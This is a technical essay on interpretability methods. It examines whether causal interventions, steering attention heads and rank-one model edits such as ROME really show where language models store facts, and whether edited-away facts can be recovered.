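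Neither reason depends on what the layer learned, which fits the finding that a random MLP in the name task supported an even stronger direction than the trained one. A rank-one edit should therefore be able to change a fact at any MLP between the layers that identify the subject and the attention that passes the result on. These layers are probably not all involved in recalling the same fact, so Makelov and colleagues conclude that at least some of the directions are illusions.

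### The reply from the developers of DAS

Researchers who had helped to develop DAS rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that a direction the model really uses can also have a large component in the kernel. Earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary with the input, and nothing keeps those directions orthogonal to the kernel.

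Their main example is a small network from the original paper. It copies its input $x$ into a hidden vector $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so the output is $x$. Makelov and colleagues treat the third entry as the faithful direction because it carries the signal. Wu and colleagues remove its kernel part, which leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and find that patching along this vector keeps only 20% of the effect. When they patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output rises to 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction seems to fail a test it should pass.

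The 20% figure holds only if the shortened vector is not rescaled. Its squared length is 0.2, and Makelov and colleagues rescale such vectors to length one before patching. Because $v$ appears twice in the patching formula, rescaling multiplies the effect by five, which restores it in full. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but this calculation shows that it would make the discrepancy smaller.

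That doesn't make the test work in this network, though. The output depends on only one direction, so removing the kernel part from the supposedly illusory direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, and rescaling leaves exactly the same vector, and both directions pass. Wu and colleagues are right that a large kernel part is not enough to show that a direction is illusory, even if their calculation doesn't establish this.

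They also object to the experiments. In the name task, the MLP direction changed the model's prediction in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. The percentages in the table above can be high even when the probabilities barely change. For example, lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would score about 50%. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a job, so one that removes half of the right name's lead matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

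Wu and colleagues' objection to the factual-recall experiment is more serious. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that this matches the network to a trivial model that always returns the other prompt's answer, and that many directions could do that. They would want a direction trained on many facts and tested on new ones.

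This seems right as a criticism of how to use DAS, but it makes the inference from editing to storage look weaker, because ROME also fits its value vector to one fact at a time. If an optimiser can easily find something that works for a single fact, then finding it is poor evidence that the fact is stored there.

The two sides partly agree. Wu and colleagues also expect such directions to be common in MLP layers, and they found hardly any information about name order in the MLPs. Patching the DAS direction in the residual stream after layer 8 produced the predicted answer in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% for the MLP activation. Wu and colleagues would call a confirmed example "latent causal structure" rather than an illusion. Under either name, an intervention can use it, but its existence does not show that the model was using it to recall anything.

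### When one direction does more than the whole layer

The null result for the whole MLP could also mean that the layer contains two working mechanisms that cancel out, rather than being idle. In the two-entry example, patching along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ adds 3 units for "Rome", and patching along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ removes 3. Makelov and colleagues consider such cancellation possible but unlikely to happen in layer after layer.

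Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a better reason to doubt it. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching along perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole vector. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the remaining directions have an opposing effect. In a two-dimensional case like the one above, the diagonal patch moves the activation along an axis where the two prompts do not differ, and the other diagonal moves it back, so the opposing effect is not a separate mechanism.

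Much of the excess comes from how researchers train the direction. The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding a higher probability for the intended answer, so it favours directions with larger effects than the model itself would produce. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared. By their standard, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole vector. ROME's search for a value vector has the same bias towards large effects.

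### How much freedom is too much

DAS is one way to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher chooses a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, swaps the value of a variable between two inputs, and checks whether the network's answer changes the way the algorithm's would. A more flexible map makes the test easier to pass.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions (for example, that every layer retains all the information in the input). In their experiments, flexible enough maps scored 100% on a version of the name task even when the language models had random weights and could not do the task.

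The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Linear maps are far more restricted, and in the same experiments they came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. So the theorem does not apply directly to ROME, whose update is linear.

Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) proved that a reversible linear map can link a direction that separates two groups of inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output, provided the groups are far enough apart. In the language model Pythia-1B, they found a map that makes the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb is singular or plural. English has no such rule, so using one would not help a model produce correct English.

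The steering direction here need not be dormant, because the model already uses it to choose between "is" and "are". This may be closer to what happens in ROME, where the edited layer can write a vector that later layers already respond to as a sign of Rome. A rank-one edit also has more freedom than a one-direction patch, which needs a mixture because it has to use the same $v$ to recognise the input and to change the output. The edit needs no mixture because $b$ and $a$ can be chosen separately.

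Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that whether this matters depends on the claim. (One of them, Christopher Potts, also co-wrote the reply to Makelov and colleagues.) They found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless when it doesn't affect the computation being studied, but it can mislead when it activates a hidden pathway. In a small circuit they built, a standard patch moves one input into the intended class only by activating a unit that stays at zero for every natural input. The output looks like confirmation, although the circuit never reaches that class this way without intervention.

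One check is to remove the supposed mechanism and see whether the model still works. Sutter, Yao and colleagues did this for two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. They had found a two-dimensional subspace of the activations that appeared to hold the carried 1, since patching it changed the tens digit as expected. Removing it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at about 99.1%. The model evidently did not need that subspace to add, but it may still have normally used it, since other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a loss.

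## Edits at randomly chosen attention heads

Most editing studies lack a basic control, which is to test the best possible edit at a location not suspected of storing the fact. When researchers do try other locations, they usually apply the same editing method everywhere, and it may suit some locations better than others. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made both comparisons for edits to a model's truthfulness. Edits at the suspected heads worked better than edits at other heads when the method was fixed, but most of that advantage disappeared when they used the best edit they could find for each head.

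### Steering towards truthful answers

The fixed recipe is the steering method introduced in *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel et al., 2023). It acts on attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention component. Each head gathers information from the tokens so far into a short vector, and an output matrix maps the vectors from all the layer's heads into the residual stream.

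Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They ran the model on questions followed by a true or a false answer and recorded each head's output at the last token. For every head, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell true answers from false ones from that head's output alone. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best in LLaMA-7B reached 83.3% accuracy.

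To steer the model, they took the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each head's output $o_h$ at every generated token:

$$o_h \leftarrow o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $\theta_h$ is the direction from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Two language models, fine-tuned as judges, graded the new answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The main score multiplies the two grades, so a model can't do well by always answering "I have no comment". For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

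Li and colleagues ran two controls on LLaMA-7B. Steering the chosen heads in random directions gave 31.2%, against 30.5% without steering and 42.3% with the proper directions. Steering all heads gave only 35.4%. They concluded that a subset of heads seems to play an outsized role in truthfulness, but they did not steer an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

Wang and Veitch added that control in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers). They chose 16 heads by probing and compared them with 16 heads picked at random, repeating the random draw 16 times and computing steering vectors the same way each time. The heads chosen by probing scored much higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This comparison alone is better evidence for a location than most studies provide.

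### Searching for the best edit

Wang and Veitch then replaced the steering vectors with trained edits. They used 60% of the questions to make 6,560 training pairs, each with a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$ to the same question $x$. Training minimised the average of

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

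where $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability for an answer and $\pi$ the edited model's. This objective, called IPO, has a finite target. With $\tau = 0.1$, the error reaches zero when the odds of the true answer over the false one have grown by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and pushing further raises the error again. That discourages changes beyond what the task needs.

The trained edit is a rank-one update to a layer's attention output matrix $W$. An ordinary rank-one update adds some vector to the residual stream, and such a vector doesn't belong to any particular head. Wang and Veitch therefore wrote the added vector as $Wb$, where $b$ has a separate block $b_h$ for each head. If $o$ is the joined output of all the heads in the layer, the edited layer produces

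$$Wo + (a^T o)\sum_h W_h b_h$$

Setting $b_h$ to zero for all but the chosen heads confines the edit to those heads. The edit has the same form as ROME's, with $a$ determining which inputs trigger the change and $Wb$ determining what the change is.

Without any restriction on the heads, this training gave a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness. (Wang and Veitch call this aligning the full model, but it only makes a rank-one update to every attention output matrix.) Confining the edits to the 16 probed heads gave about the same result. Edits at 16 random heads were often just as good, so the success at the probed heads is weak evidence that truthfulness is located there. The same random heads had appeared useless under the steering vectors.

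### Why the first comparison misled

The steering method used the same activation statistics to choose the heads and to compute the edits. When a head's outputs differ clearly between true and false answers, its probe is accurate and the difference between the two averages gives a well-defined direction. If the probe is at chance, that difference is mostly sampling noise. The method still scales the direction by $\alpha\sigma_h$, so it pushes the head as hard as the others relative to its usual variation, but in a nearly arbitrary direction.

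In Li and colleagues' control, random directions had almost no effect even at the best heads. Random heads would therefore have failed the first comparison whether or not a good edit was possible there. Wang and Veitch suggest this explanation themselves, and *IDEEA* (2026), which introduces a later steering method, also describes the directions at chance-level heads as noisy. The method still selects heads by probing, which is sensible because it can't find good directions elsewhere.

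The same problem affects the control that steered every head. Li and colleagues took its low score as a reason to intervene on only a few heads. Trained edits across all layers did far better, so at least part of the low score was due to the steering vectors.

### One head at a time

Editing 16 heads at once may give enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour. To test this, Wang and Veitch sampled 24 heads and trained a separate edit at each one. Five of these edits worked as well as tuning the full model, and none of the five heads had high probing accuracy.

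Five out of 24 is about 21%, or roughly 210 of the model's 1,024 heads, although the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 430. Suppose exactly one head held truthfulness and an edit there was certain to work. A successful edit at some head would then raise the probability that it was the right one from about 0.1% to about 0.5%. A single-head success could therefore be weak evidence in principle, but it would leave about 200 other candidates.

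The other 19 heads did worse, so location matters somewhat for very small edits. The test covered only randomly sampled heads, so it is unclear whether the heads with the best probes would have done better than average.

The restriction is also incomplete, because it confines $b$ to the chosen heads but lets $a$ respond to every head in the same layer. An edit at a random head can therefore use information about truth from another head that carries more of it, with the random head supplying only the route to the residual stream. This weakens the claim that nothing distinguishes the probed heads. The inference from editing to location still fails, since a successful edit at one head could depend on information from another.

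### Random heads in later work

*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) provides the best evidence that the choice of heads matters. They trained a fixed vector to add to each selected head's output, so the edit could not change in response to other heads. They compared several ways of selecting 3% of the heads, including a learned method that first trains scaling factors on all heads and then keeps the heads with the largest factors. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA.

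| Model | No intervention | Li and colleagues' steering | Trained, random heads | Trained, probed heads | Trained, learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5 | 29.7 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4 | 33.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1 | 32.7 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 56.7 |

The version with random heads performed worst of the three trained versions in every model, by a wide margin in Llama 2-7B. But on average it achieved more than three quarters of the gain from the learned choice, and it far outperformed untrained steering at the probed heads. On puzzles about family relationships, random heads beat probed heads in all three models. The learned method selects heads by how training affects them, so its advantage is evidence about where the model is easy to change.

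These results are compatible with those of Wang and Veitch, who also found a small advantage for the probed heads on multiple-choice questions, but not in the answers the model wrote itself. Multiple-choice scoring compares the probabilities of fixed answers, and the model may be unlikely to write any of them. Wang and Veitch say the probed heads may have a special role in what the model "knows", as opposed to what it writes, but caution that their results are not rigorous evidence for this.

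*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which describes a method for controlling which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, reports less favourable results for random heads. Steering a random half of the heads worked much worse than steering heads selected for their direct contribution to the output, and made the model's answers collapse about 17 times as often. However, this comparison did not involve training a separate edit for each set of heads, so it resembles Wang and Veitch's first experiment more than their second.

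In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied models that take images as well as text. They tested 12 sets of 100 heads that attend to the part of an image a question is about. They forced each set to attend to either the right region or a wrong one, and measured how much more probable the right answer was when the heads attended to the right region. None of the 12 sets did better than random sets from the same layers by more than chance would explain. The random sets' scores ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a study that used only one of them as a control could have reached very different conclusions depending on which one it used.

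In the most informative case, steering a selected set of heads scored 0.148, while steering random sets averaged 0.147. When Kadir and Sonntag instead prevented the selected set from attending to the image, the probability of the right answer fell by about 0.13, whereas blocking random sets had almost no effect. The model evidently relied on the selected heads, but the steering scores did not show this. A pilot with weaker steering suggested some separation between selected and random sets, which is another reason not to judge a location by one fixed intervention.

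### How far the result carries over to facts

Truthfulness is a broad behaviour, not a single stored fact like (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). A model might be made more truthful in many ways, such as by making it more sceptical of popular beliefs, and each could work at different heads. A fact edit has to change one answer, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, without changing related ones, such as the Louvre's, and Wang and Veitch's experiment has no equally narrow requirement. Attention output matrices also have a different role from MLP down-projections, where the storage claim places facts.

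If probing-selected locations have an advantage anywhere, they are likely to have one in fact editing, because CounterFact's main scores, like the multiple-choice scores, depend on the probabilities of fixed answers. But an advantage as small as the one on multiple choice would not come close to showing that the other locations store nothing.

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) bears more directly on the storage claim because it deals with facts and MLP weights. It tests unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular information while keeping the rest. The experiments used questions and answers about invented authors, and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Training changed only the outgoing weights of a tenth of the MLP neurons. Choosing that tenth at random gave a better balance of forgetting and retention than choosing it with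 any of three methods for locating the relevant neurons.

Those methods might just be bad at finding the right neurons, so Lee and colleagues made models in which they knew where the facts were stored. They taught each model the facts by training only a randomly chosen tenth of these weight vectors. Then they tried to remove the facts by changing either the same tenth or a different tenth. Across four unlearning methods, neither choice worked clearly better (all p-values were above 0.3). For one method in Llama 3.1 8B, the overall score was 0.593 at the true location and 0.586 at the other location.

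With only five random seeds per condition, a small advantage could have gone unnoticed. Both regions were also scattered over the whole network, so the experiment tests which neurons to change, not which layer. Within those limits, it shows that an editor can remove facts about equally well without changing the weights that learned them. The result also extends beyond the model's final answers. When Lee and colleagues trained each region to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never learned the facts, the wrong region did about as well as the right one.

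### Comparing locations on equal terms

A fair comparison asks how good an edit can get at each location. If $E(S)$ is the set of edits confined to location $S$ within a given budget, the quantity to compare is

$$V(S) = \max_{e \in E(S)} \text{score}(e)$$

The suspected location stands out only if its $V$ is higher than that of most other locations of the same kind and size. Kadir and Sonntag use the p-value $(b+1)/(R+1)$, where $R$ is the number of random locations and $b$ is the number of those that do at least as well as the suspected one. With 20 random locations, the p-value can't be below 1/21, or about 0.048, even if none of them does as well as the suspected one.

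In practice nobody knows the true maximum, so each location needs a thorough search. Wang and Veitch found that edits to fewer heads benefited from a higher learning rate, and their rate for single heads was 20 times their rate for all heads. If they had used the same rate for both, single heads would probably have looked weaker than they are. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of fine-tuning's poor reputation as an editing method to earlier studies' practice of training on each fact to completion before starting the next. Ordinary training on small batches of facts worked much better. They also found that earlier studies had often tuned the wrong parts of the model, so a fair search can reveal real differences between locations as well as remove false ones.

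Editing equal numbers of random and probed heads can still involve different numbers of trainable parameters. Sixteen random heads in Alpaca-7B fall in about 13 different layers on average, and each of these layers gets its own vector $a$ with 4,096 trainable numbers. Sixteen probed heads would get fewer vectors if they clustered in fewer layers. The single-head test avoids this imbalance. For facts, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) matches the number of parameters in its selected and random components, which is a better basis for comparison than the number of components.

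A large budget can also push scores at every location close to the maximum, which is what made ROME's rewrite scores at different layers hard to tell apart. A researcher can then shrink the budget until edits at random locations begin to fail, and check whether edits at the suspected location still succeed. In Wang and Veitch's experiments, edits at random heads began to fail somewhere between 16 heads and one, so any advantage for probed heads would have to appear in that range.

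## What happens to the old fact inside an edited model

ROME can change a model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from "Paris" to "Rome" by editing any one of many layers, so in most of those cases the model probably still contains whatever used to produce "Paris". Several groups have looked for the old answer inside edited models, and they usually recover it. But recovering an answer is weaker evidence about where it was stored than some of these groups suggest.

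### One mask that reverses many edits

Holmov and colleagues, in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a single change that would undo thousands of different edits. They used ROME to make 3,000 edits, each producing an edited matrix $W'_i$. They trained one binary mask $K$, with a 0 or a 1 for every weight, and ran the model with $W'_i \odot K$ in place of $W'_i$, where $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. A 0 in the mask therefore deletes a weight instead of returning it to its value before the edit. Training favored masks that made the old object more probable than the new one, deleted few weights, and kept the model's outputs close to those of the unedited model.

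The test used 1,700 ROME edits to other facts, whose answers were not in the mask's training data. For MEMIT, Holmov and colleagues inserted 1,000 facts at once, masked only one of the edited layers, and tested on 1,000 different facts. The table shows the results on the unseen edits.

| Edits | Model | Weights deleted | Old object beats new one | Same top answer as unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
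| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the old object ranked above the new one in at most 7.2% of cases. The ROME masks also worked on ten kinds of relation absent from training, with success rates of 77% in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2.

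The 82% for GPT-2 XL is probably close to the most that full restoration could score. Meng and colleagues found that the unedited model already gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of CounterFact cases, so a perfect reversal would score around 78% on a similar sample. But ranking the old object above the new one is a weak test. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the old object an average probability of only 4.5%, so in many cases the mask restored a slight preference for an answer the model would not have produced even before the edit. Agreement with the unedited model's top answer is a stricter test.

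Holmov and colleagues also ran ROME with the mask already active, and the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights. Some of this drop is expected because ROME computes its update assuming that every entry of the matrix will be used. With a tenth of the entries masked, the layer no longer returns exactly $v_*$. Testing a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop depends on which weights are masked.

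They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it, and that this is why edits often fail to change related facts. The old answer does seem to remain recoverable, but that doesn't establish whether the model had stored it outside the edited layer.

### Cancelled or stored elsewhere

ROME's update includes the term $-Wk_*$, which cancels the layer's old output for the Eiffel Tower, but subtracting the update restores the old matrix $W$. A fact stored in exactly the layer ROME edited would therefore also be recoverable, even if nothing in the network supported "Paris" while the edit was in place.

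A small example shows where the two possibilities differ. Suppose the unedited model scores "Paris" at 5 and "Rome" at 0. In one version, the layer to be edited supplies all 5 points, and in the other, the remaining layers do. ROME then finds a vector that puts "Rome" 5 points ahead. Each cell gives the score for "Paris", then "Rome".

| State of the model | Edited layer held the fact | Other layers held the fact |
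|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| After the edit | 0, 5 | 5, 10 |
| Update subtracted | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Edited layer's output deleted | 0, 0 | 5, 0 |

Subtracting the update gives the same result in both versions. To tell them apart, one can check whether the rest of the network still supports "Paris" while the edit is in place, or delete everything the edited layer writes, old contents included, and see whether "Paris" survives. (A fact can also be partly in the edited layer and partly elsewhere, in which case both tests should give intermediate results.)

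### Subtracting the update

Youssef and colleagues reversed ROME edits by removing the largest rank-one pieces of the edited matrix. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece nearly matches ROME's update, and removing it alone returned the rest of the model's predictions almost to normal. The divergence between its next-word probabilities and those of the unedited model, which is zero when the two are identical, fell from 6.04 to 0.19. Removing the eleven largest pieces recovered the original answer in 94.5% of cases.

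They suggest that the old object might still be encoded in what remains of the edited matrix. Holmov and colleagues, also working from successful reversals, place it in other pathways through the model. Both explanations fit the reversals, as we would expect from the third row of the example. Paul Youssef and Christin Seifert worked on both papers.

Youssef and colleagues also showed that the new object is easy to recover from the edited weights. They trained the other weights in the edited layer so that the model would output the new object when given only the edited matrix and a fixed, meaningless input. On edits not used in training, this recovered the new object 99% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 91% for Qwen2.5 7B. A similar method might test whether $W$ stored the old object. If $W$ had supplied "Paris", the update should contain a negative trace of it, because $-Wk_*$ is part of the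 update.

When a matrix contains several edits, removing whole pieces to reverse some of them often disturbs the others. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in GPT-2 XL, this left the model's answers unchanged for only 21% of the edits meant to be kept. Shrinking selected entries within the pieces raised this to 74%. Much of the change an edit makes is evidently specific to its own fact, even though one shared mask can disrupt most edits.

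When further training erases an edit, the old answer does not always come back. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that the model often gives a more common word of the same kind instead. In one example, the edit had replaced "Paris" with "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". If the edit had only masked an intact association with "Paris", one would expect "Paris" to return. However, fine-tuning also changes other weights and may have damaged the old association, and the observation comes from reading examples by hand.

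### Deleting the old contents as well

Holmov and colleagues' mask deletes weights from the edited matrix instead of subtracting ROME's update. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's changes to the deleted weights were on average only a tenth as large as its changes across the whole matrix, so the mask removes many weights that the edit had hardly touched. But it leaves 90% of the matrix in place, and a fact stored there could survive.

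A simpler comparison in the same paper is closer to the test in the last row of the example. Holmov and colleagues set the largest weights of the edited matrix to zero instead of training a mask, whether or not the edit had made those weights large. Zeroing roughly 40% of the weights in GPT-2 XL, or 50% in Llama 3.2, reversed most edits. Restoring the same weights to their values before the edit worked far less well.

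That asymmetry is hard to explain if the edited layer was the source of the old answer. In that case, $Wk_*$ made the model say "Paris". Returning weights to their old values restores part of $Wk_*$, while setting them to zero destroys it, so zeroing should have done worse. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the old preference comes at least partly from outside the edited matrix.

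This evidence is still not conclusive, because the score measures only whether the model finds the old object more likely than the new one. Some of these pruning methods scored above 90% on GPT-2 XL, which is more than the unedited model probably would. Heavy pruning must therefore do something besides restoring the model's original state. The evidence would be more convincing if the model's top answer also survived the deletion.

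The small effects of restoring or replacing a single MLP's output in unedited models support the same conclusion. If one layer contributes so little to the answer "Paris", an edit can't work mainly by cancelling that layer's output, although other layers can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

### Inside the model while the edit is in place

Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens to see what an edit does without undoing it. The logit lens applies the model's final step, which turns a vector into word scores, to the output of a single component. The result estimates how much that component directly adds to a given word's score. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP that ROME edits added an estimated 0.13 to the old object's score before the edit and 4.55 to the new object's score after it.

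If nothing else changes, adding 0.13 to a word's score raises its odds by about 14%, while adding 4.55 multiplies them by about 95. So the edit seems to gain far more from adding the new signal than from cancelling the old one. But the logit lens measures only direct contributions. If the storage account is right, the MLP at "Tower" writes properties that later attention selects and passes on, possibly in a form that the final step can't decode. The 0.13 may therefore understate what the layer contributed before the edit.

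Attention layers after the edit also contribute much more to the new object than they did to the old one. In Llama 3.2, where the signal at the edited layer grows only modestly, most of the increase comes from attention in layers 19 to 21. Holmov and colleagues call this overattention and argue that it makes edits succeed and keeps the old fact from surfacing.

The surge is weak evidence about the old fact, though. Attention is the only route from "Tower" to the end of the prompt, so any edit at "Tower" that changes the answer to "Rome" has to raise attention's contribution to that answer. This would happen even if the edit had replaced the only stored copy of the fact. The contribution could also grow without the model attending more to "Tower", because attention heads could give that token the same weight as before and pick up a larger vector from it.

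Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured how strongly attention heads draw on each token and found that some focus too much on the edited subject, which causes errors on other questions about it. In one of their examples, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York also gives "New York" as the tower's colour. Across 1,683 facts, unedited GPT-J preferred the correct answer to the edit's object on 79.7% of such questions, but on only 11.9% after editing with ROME. When Wang and colleagues restored the original attention patterns in ten consecutive layers, the probability of the edit's object fell by 54% in one test and 90% in another.

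Wang and colleagues then added a penalty to ROME's search for $v_*$ that discourages heads from attending to the subject more than any head in the same layer did before the edit. The score on unrelated questions rose to 27.8%. Success on the edited prompt hardly moved, from 99.88% to 99.76%, and success on paraphrases fell from 99.6% to 96.4%. If edits depended on excess attention, the penalty should have lowered both success rates more. The penalty doesn't remove all of the excess, so edits may still need some of it, but the result counts somewhat against the claim that overattention makes them work.

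The MLPs after the edited layer matter more to the question of storage. Holmov and colleagues report that these MLPs behave much the same for edited and original facts. They take this as a sign that the MLPs still process the original knowledge, as the "elsewhere" account would predict. But an MLP's contribution would also look the same if it now added as much to "Rome" as it once added to "Paris", and in that case it would no longer favour the old answer.

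After MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, the MLPs in the edited layers contributed more to the old object than they had before. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the edits work by cancelling support for the old object. One possible explanation is that the new vectors raise the scores of a whole class of words, such as all cities, and raise the new object's score the most.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, came to a different view of the MLPs. They define the contribution of a component with output $c$ to a word $y$ as

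$$\log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream before the component adds to it. They compared these contributions before and after editing in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, using around 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method. In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers did most of the work of promoting the new object. Attention and MLPs in the middle layers together lowered the old one.

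The disagreement with Holmov and colleagues could come at least partly from Cao and colleagues' use of log probability as a measure. A word's log probability falls when a rival's score rises, even if its own score stays the same. Suppose "Paris" has a score of 2 and "Rome" has a score of 0, with no other candidates. "Paris" then has a probability of 0.88. A component that adds 4 to the score for "Rome" and nothing to the score for "Paris" cuts the probability of "Paris" to 0.12, which lowers its log probability by 2 units.

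Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern for in-context editing, which puts the new fact and some worked examples into the prompt and changes no weights. Any association the model had stored must still be intact. A drop in the old object's contributions is therefore not evidence that an edit has overwritten anything, and the rise in attention's contribution to the new object does not show which layer held the old one.

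### Prompts that bring the old answer back

Some prompts make an edited model give the old answer even though the edit is still in its weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call such edits superficial. In their example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as the US president names Joe Biden again if the prompt begins with the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They also tried prefixes that summarise the old answer's Wikipedia article or repeat the old answer.

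After being edited with ROME, Llama 3 8B Instruct reverted to the old answer in 55% of cases after a Wikipedia summary, 62% after repetition and 38% after a question. The test set contains only prompts that had already caused a reversion in a model edited with ROME or one of two other methods, so these rates don't estimate how often edits fail in general.

A bigger problem for the storage question is that the prefixes contain the old answer, so the model might just be copying it. Xie and colleagues traced the reversals to certain attention heads in late layers. Switching off the heads whose outputs pointed most strongly to the old answer cut its average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. They describe these heads as encoding the original knowledge, but heads that copy names from earlier in the prompt would produce the same result. At the last subject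 token, where facts are recalled on ROME's account, the old answer ranked below the new one throughout the earlier layers, so Xie and colleagues found little sign of the original association building up again there. Testing a prefix that names a third person would show how much of the effect is copying.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, avoid this problem by using one prefix for all facts. The prefix consists of 16 trained vectors, instead of words, that go before the prompt. They trained it on 1,000 edited facts to recover the model's answers from before the edit, then tested it on 1,000 others. Averaged over three models and five editing methods (MEMIT and four more recent ones), the prefix recovered the unedited model's top answer for 80% of the test facts. A prefix made of actual text did so for 49%.

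Since the weights stay as the edit left them, this looks like better evidence that the old fact survives elsewhere. But similarly trained prefixes also raised factual recall in unedited models, by an average of 54% relative to ordinary prompting, so some of the effect may be unrelated to editing. The prefix also comes before the subject, so attention can carry its influence to "Tower" and change the key there. A ROME edit acts on the changed key only in proportion to the overlap coefficient $p$, which is 1 for the edited key itself. If the prefix pushes $p$ close to zero, the edit has little effect and the layer returns roughly its old output, including any fact that was stored in $W$. The same can happen with MEMIT, whose updates also depend on the key. Baser and colleagues' result would be much stronger evidence of storage elsewhere if the old answer came back while $p$ stayed close to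 1.

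## The same methods applied to grammar

If finding a few responsible neurons or making a clean edit showed that a model stores a fact in particular weights, the same result for a grammar rule would show that the model stores the rule in particular weights. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied ROME and the search for knowledge neurons, two methods developed for facts, to number agreement. This is the rule that makes "these horses" right and "this horses" wrong.

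### How the neuron search works

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed that a handful of MLP neurons express each fact. They worked with BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. For "The capital of Ireland is ___", they asked how much each of the 36,864 MLP neurons at the blank contributes to the probability of "Dublin".

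Let $\bar w$ be a neuron's normal activation, and $P(w)$ the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the value $w$. The neuron's score is

$$\text{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

This technique, called integrated gradients, raises the neuron from zero to its normal value and adds up the changes in probability along the way. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps, but as they define it, its exact value is the normal probability minus the probability with the neuron set to zero, $P(\bar w) - P(0)$. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.52 with the neuron set to zero, the score is 0.08.

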